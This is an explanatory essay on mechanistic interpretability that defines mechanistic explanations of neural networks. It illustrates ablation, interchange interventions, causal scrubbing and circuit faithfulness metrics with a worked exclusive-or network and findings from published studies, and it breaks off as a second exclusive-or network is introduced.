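# What It Means to Explain a Neural Network on a Dataset, and Whether One Correct Explanation Exists

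## What is a mechanistic explanation of a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. When the work succeeds, it produces a mechanistic explanation, which consists of an algorithm claimed to account for the network's behaviour and a statement of where in the network each step takes place. Judging such a claim requires some background on both networks and explanation, since philosophers of science were debating what it means to explain a thing by its parts well before anyone tried it on a neural network.

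### Networks, activations and data

A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Most of the steps happen in units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by constants (its weights), adds the results and another constant (its bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves a positive total z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation, as is the list of outputs from a whole layer of units.

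A training program normally sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a dataset, a collection of example inputs with the answers the network should give. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) follows the usual formal picture and treats the dataset as a sample from an unknown probability distribution, in which some inputs are more likely than others. A network's behaviour on a dataset is its outputs, or a score computed from them, over a stated set or distribution of inputs.

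The network below is small enough to work through by hand. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 or 1, and has two hidden units, meaning units that sit between the input and the output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2, and the label is 1 if the output exceeds 0.5, otherwise 0.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output | label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
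| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The label is the exclusive-or of the two inputs, so it is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. If the four possible input pairs are equally likely, we know the full distribution and can observe all of the network's behaviour on it in four runs. This is never true of a network that people use in practice.

Exclusive-or is a standard teaching example because a plain weighted sum cannot compute it. *Goodfellow Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025), a set of notes on a well-known textbook, explains that the two inputs with label 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the other two. Algebra gives the same result. For any sum w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, the values at (0,1) and (1,0) add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, and so do the values at (0,0) and (1,1). If the two mixed inputs both score above 0.5, their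 total is above 1, so at least one of the other two must also score above 0.5. The hidden units avoid this limit because they are nonlinear.

### Three things one may want explained

Someone who asks for an explanation of this network may be asking why it scores four out of four. The answer here is uninteresting, because a person chose the constants to produce that score. For a trained network, the question is deep and belongs to learning theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on that theory, organises it around the questions of which functions deep networks can approximate efficiently, why training finds useful weights, and why networks with so much capacity do well on inputs outside the training sample. A good answer to any of these questions need not mention any individual unit in the network.

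A different question is which function the network computes on the data. For the small network, the input and label columns of the table show that it computes whether the two inputs differ. Nobody can write out such a table for an image classifier or a language model, so any short description of the function is already a hypothesis.

The next question, which gives mechanistic interpretability its name, is how the parts compute that function. A lookup table with four rows would give the same labels as the small network but contain nothing like h1 or h2. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field is commonly motivated this way, because many algorithms can solve a given task and success at it does not reveal which one is at work. They also caution that careful study of edge cases and of how a system breaks down can favour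 one algorithm over another without anyone looking inside the network. Researchers who do look inside, they add, still have to study behaviour, because a part's role is its contribution to what the whole system does.

Researchers do not always keep the questions separate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that the thing to explain about a network is how it generalises, using regularities in its training data to handle inputs it has not met. That sounds like the learning theorist's question, but they look for the answer in the structures that training has left inside the network. Simon and colleagues want both kinds of explanation. They propose that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, would be the physics of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability its biology. They think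 interpretability researchers have mostly described which mechanisms trained networks contain and have done less to explain why those mechanisms form.

### Why the weights are not enough

Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and error in a neural network, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding it to its complexity rather than to hidden parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to the position of a physicist who knows all the particles and forces exactly and can move each atom at will. They call it a paradox that such complete knowledge of the lowest level is not enough to understand the system, or even to predict and control what it does.

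One kind of explanation is a trace of the network's arithmetic on a single input, which can be written down directly from the weights. For the input (1,1), the trace is 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, then 2 − 2·1 = 0, which does not exceed 0.5, so the label is 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a trace the straightforward explanation and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output on this input. They still rate it a poor explanation because it is long and gives little insight. Length is not a problem in this small network, since three lines of arithmetic are about as short as any account of exclusive-or could be. But a trace through a network with billions of weights contains billions of operations for one input, and each new input needs a new trace.

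Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain what the trace lacks using three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982 for machines that process information. The computational level covers what the machine's task is, why that task is the appropriate one, and the logic by which it can be done. The algorithmic level covers how the input and output are represented and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level covers how physical material carries out the procedure. For the small network, the task is to report whether the inputs differ. The algorithm is to count the ones and subtract two if there are two of them. The implementation is eight constants, a few additions and multiplications, and whatever chip performs them.

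On this scheme, a list of weights belongs to the implementation level, where researchers already know practically everything, and a mechanistic explanation must describe the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that it should be detailed enough for someone to turn it into a working program, as with pseudocode. The requirement comes from neuroscience, where Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, wanted models of the brain that omit much of the detail but can still be executed. "Count the ones, and if there are two, subtract two" meets that standard, but "The network detects disagreement between its inputs" only restates the task.

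### Parts, activities and organisation

The word "mechanistic" has a history in philosophy, and several writers think the field should draw on it. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence) collects the standard accounts. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, writing in 2000, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that together they bring about some phenomenon. Entities are parts with properties such as location and structure, and activities are what produces change. Stuart Glennan had earlier emphasised parts that interact according to causal laws. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen describe mechanistic explanation as explaining why by explaining how.

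All of these accounts start from the phenomenon and include a part because of what it contributes to that phenomenon. To apply them, an investigator breaks the system's overall activity into simpler operations (decomposition), then finds the component that performs each one (localisation). In the small network, h1 counts the ones, h2 detects whether both inputs are on, and the output unit subtracts twice the second result from the first. The components are organised so that h1 and h2 work in parallel on the same inputs and the output unit receives both results.

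Rabiza also stresses that mechanisms are nested. Each component's operation is itself a phenomenon produced by smaller parts. How far down an explanation goes depends on what the people asking for it accept without further explanation. For example, they can understand how a network computes exclusive-or without knowing how a chip multiplies.

Applying this picture to neural networks raises a problem, because entities in biology are physical things, while a neuron in a network is a number in a calculation. Rabiza admits that it may not be clear how network structures qualify as entities, and assumes that neurons are mathematical abstractions of components of the physical hardware. This assumption is weak because the same network can run on different chips, with its numbers stored in different places. Causal language still applies in a more modest sense, because an experimenter can change the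 value of h2 in the middle of a computation and observe the effect on the output, whatever the hardware.

### Features, circuits and ablation

In large networks, individual neurons are often the wrong parts to study because many of them respond to several unrelated properties of the input. Researchers therefore work with features and circuits.

The word "feature" has two meanings, and Williams and colleagues attribute much confusion to switching between them. It can mean something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, or a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive tone in a sentence. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. "Feature" is best kept for the content, a property of the input that researchers think some part of the network represents.

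Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when an activation represents a property rather than merely correlating with it. The criteria can be applied, for example, to h2 in the small network and the property "both inputs are 1".

The activation must carry information about the property, and h2 does, since it is 1 for the input (1,1) and 0 for the other three. The network must also use that information, in the sense that removing it makes performance worse. Setting h2 to zero on every input changes the outputs to 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the label for (1,1) becomes wrong. Finally, the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. Copying h2 = 1 from the run on (1,1) into the run on (0,1) changes the output there to 1 − 2 = −1 and the label to 0, which is the correct label for (1,1). By these criteria h2 represents "both inputs are 1", at least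 on the four inputs in the table.

Setting h2 to zero is an example of ablation, which means removing or replacing a part's activation to see whether the network's behaviour changes. What an ablation appears to show depends on the replacement. With h2 at zero, the network computes inclusive *or*, and one of the four labels changes. A common alternative is to hold the unit at its average over the dataset, which for h2 is 0.25. The outputs are then −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Since 0.5 does not exceed the threshold of 0.5, the labels become 0, 0, 0 and 1. The network now computes logical *and*, and three of the four labels change. The tie at the threshold makes this case extreme, but anyone who ablates a part of a real network also has to choose a replacement.

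A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that, according to the researchers who describe it, produces some behaviour. Circuits form during training and are not designed by the programmers. The example that philosophers discuss most is the curve detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues studied over several years. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes the investigation in some detail. The circuit spans five early layers and has around 50,000 parameters. For each neuron, Olah's team first generated an artificial image that maximises its activation, and they sorted the neurons into families by what those images showed. They then followed the connections backwards from the curve detectors to the input. They concluded that filters for simple edges and stripes feed units for rough lines, which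 feed units for lines and early curves, and that these combine into curves.

They also tested the rival hypothesis that the neurons respond to certain curved objects rather than to curves in general. The neurons responded to curves in synthetic images whatever their colour or fill, which is evidence against the rival. One member of the team then set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, following the proposed algorithm, and found that its responses closely resembled those of the original. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed had it been false. It is certainly stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of images. The comparison most directly shows that the algorithm is sufficient to produce very similar responses. The evidence that the trained weights work in the same way comes mainly from the earlier tracing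 of the connections, and there are formal tests for checking this kind of agreement inside a network. The explanation covers only curve detection, not how InceptionV1 tells a dog from a cat.

### An attempt at a definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the most explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability to date. They propose that an explanation of a neural network qualifies if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

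*Model-level* means that the explanation concerns the network alone. Strictly speaking, a language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The product that people talk to is a larger system that includes a rule for picking tokens, instructions, and perhaps tools or several models working together. An explanation that relies on the reasoning such a system writes out before it answers explains the system, so it falls outside the definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that this boundary is an accident of the field's history, and that when the system around the network is complicated, an account of the network may explain little of what users see.

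*Ontic* explanations refer to things that really exist. An explanation that relies on convenient fictions is not ontic, even if it helps somebody predict or understand a phenomenon. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pen that falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation has a proper causal sequence but fails because there is no aether. Of all the conditions, this is the hardest to apply to networks. Weights and activations clearly exist, but researchers posit features, much as physicists once posited particles that they could not see. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that there may be no clear test for whether a feature is real. They argue instead that it would be a miracle for an explanation to keep predicting a network's activations correctly if its entities were not at least roughly real.

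An explanation is *causal-mechanistic* if it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. Many respectable explanations do not. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real entities but gives no steps. A correlation between ice cream sales and shark attacks is useful for prediction but doesn't identify a process. Saying that the heart exists to pump blood gives its purpose rather than a process. Saying that a metal rod expands because all metals expand when heated appeals to a law. The causal-mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the atoms vibrate harder, which increases the average distance between them. For the small network, "it labels (1,1) as 0 because it computes exclusive-or" is like the appeal to a law, while the causal explanation follows the computation from the input through h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 to the output.

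The paper does not discuss the term *falsifiable* separately, so one has to take it in its ordinary sense, that some possible observation would count against the explanation. The claim that h2 detects two active inputs is falsifiable in this sense because it implies that setting h2 to zero does not change the labels for the other three inputs. A change in any of those labels would have refuted it.

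These conditions define a type of explanation, but an explanation of that type can still be false. Suppose someone claims that h2 becomes active whenever the first input is 1, and that this is how the network computes its labels. The claim is only about the network, names a real unit, describes a causal route and can be refuted. It is also false, as the row for (1,0) in the table shows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat their four conditions as necessary and add a separate aim, that an explanation should match the network's steps and not only its outputs.

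Researchers still use the term "mechanistic interpretability" differently despite this definition. Williams and colleagues apply it to any attempt to explain a network by its underlying causal mechanisms, including older work in explainable AI with the same aim. Kästner and Crook distinguish it by how researchers coordinate many methods and refine their hypotheses as they go. They include representation engineering, the search for high-level concepts in a network's activations, although its proponents present it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term more narrowly, excluding interpretability research that stops at identifying concepts.

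In April 2026 Simon and colleagues reported that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Many researchers work from the assumptions that activations encode the variables of some internal computation, that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can at least partly understand. They often also assume, for instance, that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, or that it matters for only a small fraction of inputs. Simon and colleagues want theorists to find out where such assumptions hold and where they fail, and they list a precise definition of features, circuits and mechanisms among ten open problems that they expect theory to solve within a decade.

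## How is an explanation tested against a network's internals?

A mechanistic explanation ties the steps of an algorithm to parts of a network, so researchers can test it by replacing some of those parts' activations during a run and checking whether the output is what it should be if the explanation is true. There are three main tests. Circuit error measures how well a small part of the network performs the task on its own. Interchange interventions check whether a given part carries a given variable of the algorithm. Causal scrubbing replaces activations throughout the network with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is true. The tests become stricter in roughly this order, although interchange interventions can catch one kind of mistake that causal scrubbing misses.

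### Circuit error

Anyone who names a circuit implies that the rest of the network matters little for the behaviour in question, and the obvious check is to ablate the rest. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the ablated network in the notation of causal inference, which comes to this:

C(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every activation a outside the circuit

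Here M(x) is the full network's output on input x, and ã is the value that the experimenter puts in place of a. The "do" marks a value that someone sets by hand instead of letting the network compute it. The circuit error is the average gap between the two outputs over the dataset D:

circuit error = average over x in D of d(M(x), C(x))

Researchers choose the distance d, which can be the squared difference between the outputs, or 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they agree. For language models, a common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

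In the small network for exclusive-or, h1 counts the ones in the input, h2 is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the output is h1 − 2·h2. Suppose someone claims that h1 alone is the circuit. To test this, we ablate h2. We can set it to zero or to its average, as before, or we can resample it, which means giving it the value it has on a randomly drawn input (0 three times out of four, otherwise 1).

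| Replacement for h2 | Mean squared error against the full network | Share of labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1/4 |
| Average over the dataset | 0.75 | 3/4 |
| Resampled | 1.5 | 5/16 |

The claim fails for every replacement, since each one changes at least a quarter of the labels. The replacement that does the least damage differs between the two columns. The average gives the smallest squared error, because no other constant has a smaller expected squared distance from h2, but it also changes the most labels.

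Published scores are usually normalised. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper from 2026, uses a typical formula, where m is some score for performance on the task and ∅ is the network with everything ablated:

faithfulness(C) = (average of m(C) − average of m(∅)) / (average of m(M) − average of m(∅))

A value of 1 means that the circuit scores as well as the full network on average, and 0 means that it scores no better than a fully ablated network. The paper also checks for completeness by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the network. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the same formula should then give 0. Some researchers also compare a circuit with random ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, another 2026 paper, compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and all 75 beat every random set. This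 is some evidence for the circuits, but it is weak, since a random set of connections is unlikely to do anything useful.

The normalised score compares averages, so a circuit that scores too high on some inputs and too low on others can get a perfect 1. The raw circuit error does not have this weakness. Neither measure shows what the parts are doing. A circuit with zero error could be running any algorithm that gives the right outputs, and the whole network is trivially a circuit with zero error.

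### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

To test what part of a network computes, researchers run the network on one input, the base, but replace some activations with the values they take on another input, the source. They work out in advance what the proposed algorithm would output after the matching swap, then compare that with the network's output.

One explanation of the small network is that h1 computes OR (at least one input is 1), h2 computes AND (both are 1), and the answer is 1 if OR holds and AND does not. We can test it by putting h1 from a run on (1,1), the source, into a run on (1,0), the base. The network then has h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, so its output is 2 and its label is 1. The same swap in the algorithm takes OR = 1 from the source and AND = 0 from the base, so the answer is also 1. The labels agree, but the network's output is 2 where the algorithm's answer is 1,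 and the network never outputs 2 on a real input.

The share of such swaps that come out right is the interchange-intervention accuracy:

IIA = share of pairs (base b, source s) for which the network, run on b with h1 taken from s, gives the same answer as the algorithm, run on b with OR taken from s

Four possible inputs give 16 pairs, and the labels agree on all of them, so IIA is 100%. It stays at 100% if we swap h2 instead, or swap both units using two different sources. If we also require the output number to match, only 10 of the 16 swaps of h1 pass, or 62.5%. The explanation "count the ones, and if there are two, subtract two", with the count in h1, passes all 16 whether we compare labels or output numbers.

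A wrong explanation scores lower even when its algorithm always gives the right answer. Suppose the proposed algorithm computes exclusive-or by storing the first input and checking whether the second differs from it, and the explanation claims that h1 is where the network stores the first input. If the base is (0,0) and the source is (0,1), h1 becomes 1 and the network's label becomes 1. The algorithm compares the source's first input, 0, with the base's second input, 0, and gives 0. The labels agree on only 9 of the 16 pairs, for an IIA of about 56%. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab point out that ordinary accuracy cannot reveal this mismatch, because it is measured only on runs without interventions.

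The theory behind the test is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the network L and the algorithm H as causal models, that is, as sets of variables with rules that fix each variable's value from others. An alignment assigns groups of network variables to variables of the algorithm and leaves some out as irrelevant. It comes with a map τ that translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

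τ(L after I) = H after ω(I)

We can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into a state of the algorithm, or we can translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. If both methods always give the same state, mathematicians say that the diagram commutes. IIA is a graded version of this condition, which is useful because trained networks rarely satisfy it exactly.

This requirement can be met, though. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the two results. Three shapes allow 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two. The researchers used code to confirm that the network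 and the algorithm agreed on every intervention the alignment covers.

The theory also shows why the explanation that puts the first input in h1 fails. Geiger and colleagues construct τ for the intermediate variables by running inputs through both models and recording which activation goes with which value. But h1 is 1 on both (0,1) and (1,0), while the first input is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. No function can map h1 = 1 to both values, so the abstraction cannot hold under that alignment.

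Translating into OR works because it merges h1 = 1 and h1 = 2 into a single value. Geiger and colleagues build every alignment from three operations: dropping variables, grouping variables, and merging values in this way. They defend merging with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. Similarly, OR is the right variable for explaining the label, which is the same whether h1 is 1 or 2, but it is too coarse for explaining the output number, which differs between the two.

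### Distributed alignment search

In the small network we could look for OR in h1 because there were only two units to consider. In larger networks a variable may be spread over many units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate the problem on a network that computes logical *and*. Its two hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

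h1 = cos(20°)·x1 − sin(20°)·x2

h2 = sin(20°)·x1 + cos(20°)·x2

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, with "true" if this is above 0

The network gets all four cases right. If we align h1 with the first input and h2 with the second, and replace h1 in a run on (0,1) with its value from a run on (1,1), the algorithm has two true inputs and should output "true". But h1 is 0.60 on (1,1) and h2 is 0.94 on (0,1), so the network outputs −0.26, which is "false", and the explanation fails in these coordinates. If we rotate the pair (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees before the swap, the new coordinates are exactly x1 and x2. The same swap then gives an output of 0.08, which is "true", and every other swap also gives the right answer.

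A distributed interchange intervention does this in the general case. It applies a rotation R to a group of activations, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with those from the source run, and then undoes the rotation so that the network can continue. Distributed alignment search finds R by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train networks. It adjusts only the rotation, keeping the network and the algorithm fixed, so that as many swaps as possible have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

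The researchers tested the method on a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality. In its first layer, they found rotations with an IIA of up to 100% for the algorithm that checks both pairs. The best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of individual neurons reached 60%, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one reached 73%. An alternative algorithm, in which the layer stores the first shape, scored around 50%, which is chance. These figures are the best of three searches and were measured on the same examples used to find the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated.

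In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word, as with "dog" and "mammal". The network matched an algorithm that stores whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100%. But the part of the network that matched this variable could itself be split into parts that stored the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 97 to 98%. So the network was apparently storing the words rather than the relation between them. The same search failed in the hierarchical equality network, which suggests that this network really had computed whether the shapes matched. A high IIA shows that an activation plays the causal role of a variable, but further tests are needed to find out what form the information takes.

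A search can also succeed by finding structure that the network does not use. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by running the search on networks with random weights, which perform at chance. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was much larger than the input. A map more flexible than a rotation would increase this risk, because it has more ways to make the swaps come out right.

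### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually swaps one or two variables at a time. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) proposes replacing everything that an explanation allows to be replaced, all in the same run. The method also requires a precise statement of what is being explained.

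We want to explain the expectation E[f(x)], the average of a function f over inputs x drawn from a dataset D. Usually f runs the network on x and computes its loss, which measures how wrong the output is. In that case, we are explaining why the network's average loss on D is as low as it is.

A hypothesis consists of a graph G, a graph I and a correspondence c between them. G contains the steps that compute f, and may be a rewritten form of the network as long as it gives the same value as f on every input in D. I, the interpretation, has simpler steps that people can understand. The correspondence c matches each node of I to its own node of G and preserves the connections between nodes. Under the hypothesis, any node of G without a match in I is unimportant. For the small network, G could have the nodes h1 and h2 and a final node that computes the output and its squared distance from the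 correct label. In I, the nodes matched to h1 and h2 would be OR and AND.

The algorithm then works backwards from the end of the network:

1. Draw a reference input x at random from D and start at the final node.
2. For each node that feeds into the current one and has a partner in I, draw a new input at random from those on which the partner has the same value as it has on x.
3. Compute that node's activation for the new input, treating its own inputs in the same way, and so on back to the network's input.
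4. For nodes without a partner, use their activations on a random input from D, with the same random input for all such nodes that feed into the same place.
5. Compute f from these mixed activations. Repeat many times and take the average, which is the scrubbed expectation.

If the hypothesis is right, all these replacements are harmless, so the scrubbed expectation should be close to E[f(x)]. Different paths through the network may receive different inputs, so the final output may combine parts of runs that share only the supposedly important properties.

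Suppose the small network's four inputs are equally likely and the hypothesis is that h1 carries only OR. When the reference input is (0,0), nothing changes, because no other input has an OR of 0. For the other three reference inputs, h1 is computed from an input chosen at random from (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), so it is 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. The value of h2 never changes, because inputs with the same AND also have the same h2.

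- For (0,1) and (1,0) the correct output is 1. The scrubbed output is 1 or 2, with an expected squared error of 1/3.
- For (1,1) the correct output is 0. The scrubbed output is 1 − 2 = −1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, with an expected squared error of 2/3.

The mean squared error over the four reference inputs is (0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3)/4 = 1/3, compared with 0 for the original network. But every label stays the same, because 2 is still above the threshold and −1 is still below it.

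To judge whether 1/3 is large, Chan and colleagues compare it with a baseline in which they shuffle the labels, so that each output meets the label of a random input:

% of loss recovered = 100 × (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

Half of the small network's outputs are 1 and half are 0, as are the labels, so a shuffled output differs from its label half the time and the shuffled loss is 1/2. The OR hypothesis recovers (1/2 − 1/3)/(1/2 − 0), or 33%, of the loss. The table compares it with two other hypotheses about h1, first with squared error as the loss and then with the share of wrong labels. In all three hypotheses, h2 carries AND.

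| What h1 carries | Scrubbed squared error | Recovered | Scrubbed share of wrong labels | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | 1 | −100% | 5/16 | 37.5% |
| Only OR | 1/3 | 33% | 0 | 100% |
| The sum x1 + x2 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The OR hypothesis succeeds completely or fails badly depending on the loss we choose. It leaves out that h1 is 2 on the input (1,1), which the network needs in order to cancel the 2 that the output unit subtracts. This omission is a flaw only if we wanted to explain the exact output. The IIA results split the same way, so the disagreement comes from the metric and not from the test. Because the metric determines which explanations pass, researchers have to choose and defend it before they run the test.

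The percentage of loss recovered also depends on the baseline. Guessing 0.5 on every input gives a squared error of 1/4, which is lower than the shuffled loss. With that as the baseline, the OR hypothesis would recover −33% instead of 33%. Chan and colleagues know that their baseline is higher than the loss of a sensible guess, but they chose it because they want to explain why the network makes the particular guesses it does. They also warn that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

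Causal scrubbing is strict because it makes so many replacements, but it uses the interpretation only to decide which inputs count as equivalent. The hypothesis that h1 carries "neither input is 1" therefore gets the same result as the hypothesis that it carries OR, since both sort the four inputs into the same groups. Geiger and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that the method never intervenes on the algorithm. It swaps in activations that should leave the behaviour unchanged, while an interchange intervention can swap in one that should change the answer, to test whether it changes in the right way. Chan and colleagues say that their test cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis.

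The researchers tried scrubbing on two small transformers, the type of network that language models use. The first checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The broad claims from the team's earlier analysis of it held up, but some of the more detailed claims about how it represents information held up only in part. The second is a two-layer language model with induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. Scrubbing showed that these heads also used information from several other sources to decide where to look. In both cases, the method found gaps in explanations that the researchers had overrated.

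Researchers often do not run causal scrubbing in full, partly because it can take too much computation. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths through a transformer grows exponentially with its number of layers, which can make the full procedure impractical. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper, reports that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than a test with mean ablation, which replaces each ablated part with its average value. The paper uses mean ablation instead and describes full causal scrubbing as a goal for future work.

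### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Most published circuits therefore rest on some version of circuit error, and there are many versions. Miller and colleagues list six choices that an experimenter has to make:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, attention heads (the parts that move information between words) or single neurons;
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections between them, or entire paths from input to output;
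- what to put in place of the original activation;
- whether to ablate at every word of the text or only at some;
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Then they retested known circuits, mainly the best-studied one, in the language model GPT-2. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found it by hand for a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang's team measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name the circuit preserves. For each of the two names the model computes a logit, a raw score that it later turns into a probability, and the measure is

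% of logit difference recovered = 100 × (circuit's logit for the correct name − its logit for the wrong name) / (the same difference in the full model)

Miller and colleagues found that this kind of score was highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation, both for IOI and for other known circuits. They concluded that a faithfulness score partly reflects the experimenter's choices, because the ablation determines what task the circuit has to do. For example, replacing activations with their average over many similar sentences with other names removes information about which names occur but keeps everything the sentences have in common. A circuit can then score well without any of the parts that handle grammar. With zero ablation, it would need those parts too.

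More recent experiments support this. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested Wang's circuit and three others found by automated methods for the same task. They used mean ablation, resampling from sentences with three different names, and optimal ablation, where the replacements are constants learned to keep the outputs as close as possible to the full model's.

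| IOI circuit in GPT-2 small | Mean ablation | Resampling | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's circuit, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

These scores are normalised, so 1 is a perfect match with the model's average performance. Of the circuits compared, the one from Edge Pruning is the furthest from 1 under mean ablation but the closest under resampling. It does well under resampling partly because the researchers required a high resampling score, on a separate set of examples, when they selected it. This supports the point that a circuit can fit the ablation used to choose it.

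*Circuit Condensation*, also from 2026, found a larger effect in circuits that complete the documentation of a computer program. Under mean ablation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The researchers had built all of them with a different ablation, which takes replacement values from corrupted prompts. They suggest that circuits are more sensitive to the choice of ablation when a larger share of connections is ablated, and report that the circuits that withstood other ablations generally kept most of the network.

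The choice of ablation method sometimes makes no difference, perhaps because removing a few important parts is a milder intervention than removing everything except a few. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a language model that had learned from examples to add one to every sum, and ablated only the few attention heads it identified as responsible for the extra one. With each of zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement tailored to each example, the model gave the altered answer 0% of the time and the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Some researchers now measure how much the results depend on the method. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026) tests the same sets of heads by removing them and by patching in both directions, without assuming that there is one circuit independent of the method.

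Zhang and colleagues also examined a problem that no choice of ablation solves. A circuit can match a model's correct answers but not its mistakes. Under mean ablation, the four circuits agreed with GPT-2 on 97.3 to 99.5% of the sentences where it gave the correct name, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those where it gave the wrong one. Wang's circuit, which has a faithfulness score of 0.956, reproduced 15.2% of the mistakes. This barely affects the average because mistakes are rare. One test set of 26,000 sentences had 225, or less than 1%. Because mistakes may be close calls, where a slight disturbance can change the answer, the researchers also compared them with correct answers that were equally close. On IOI, a gap remained for all four circuits, though the comparison closed some of the gap on other tasks.

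This is awkward for an explanation of how the model works, because a circuit that gives the right answer where the model gives the wrong one is doing something else. But the missing computations are in the model. The researchers searched for attention heads that would restore the mistakes and added them to Wang's circuit. The share of mistakes it reproduced on new sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. This added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence to the circuit.

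## Do networks that give the same answers work the same way inside?

The circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested gave some different answers from GPT-2, but two networks can also agree on every input and still differ inside. Here is a second network for exclusive-or:

g1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

g2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

output = g1 + g2

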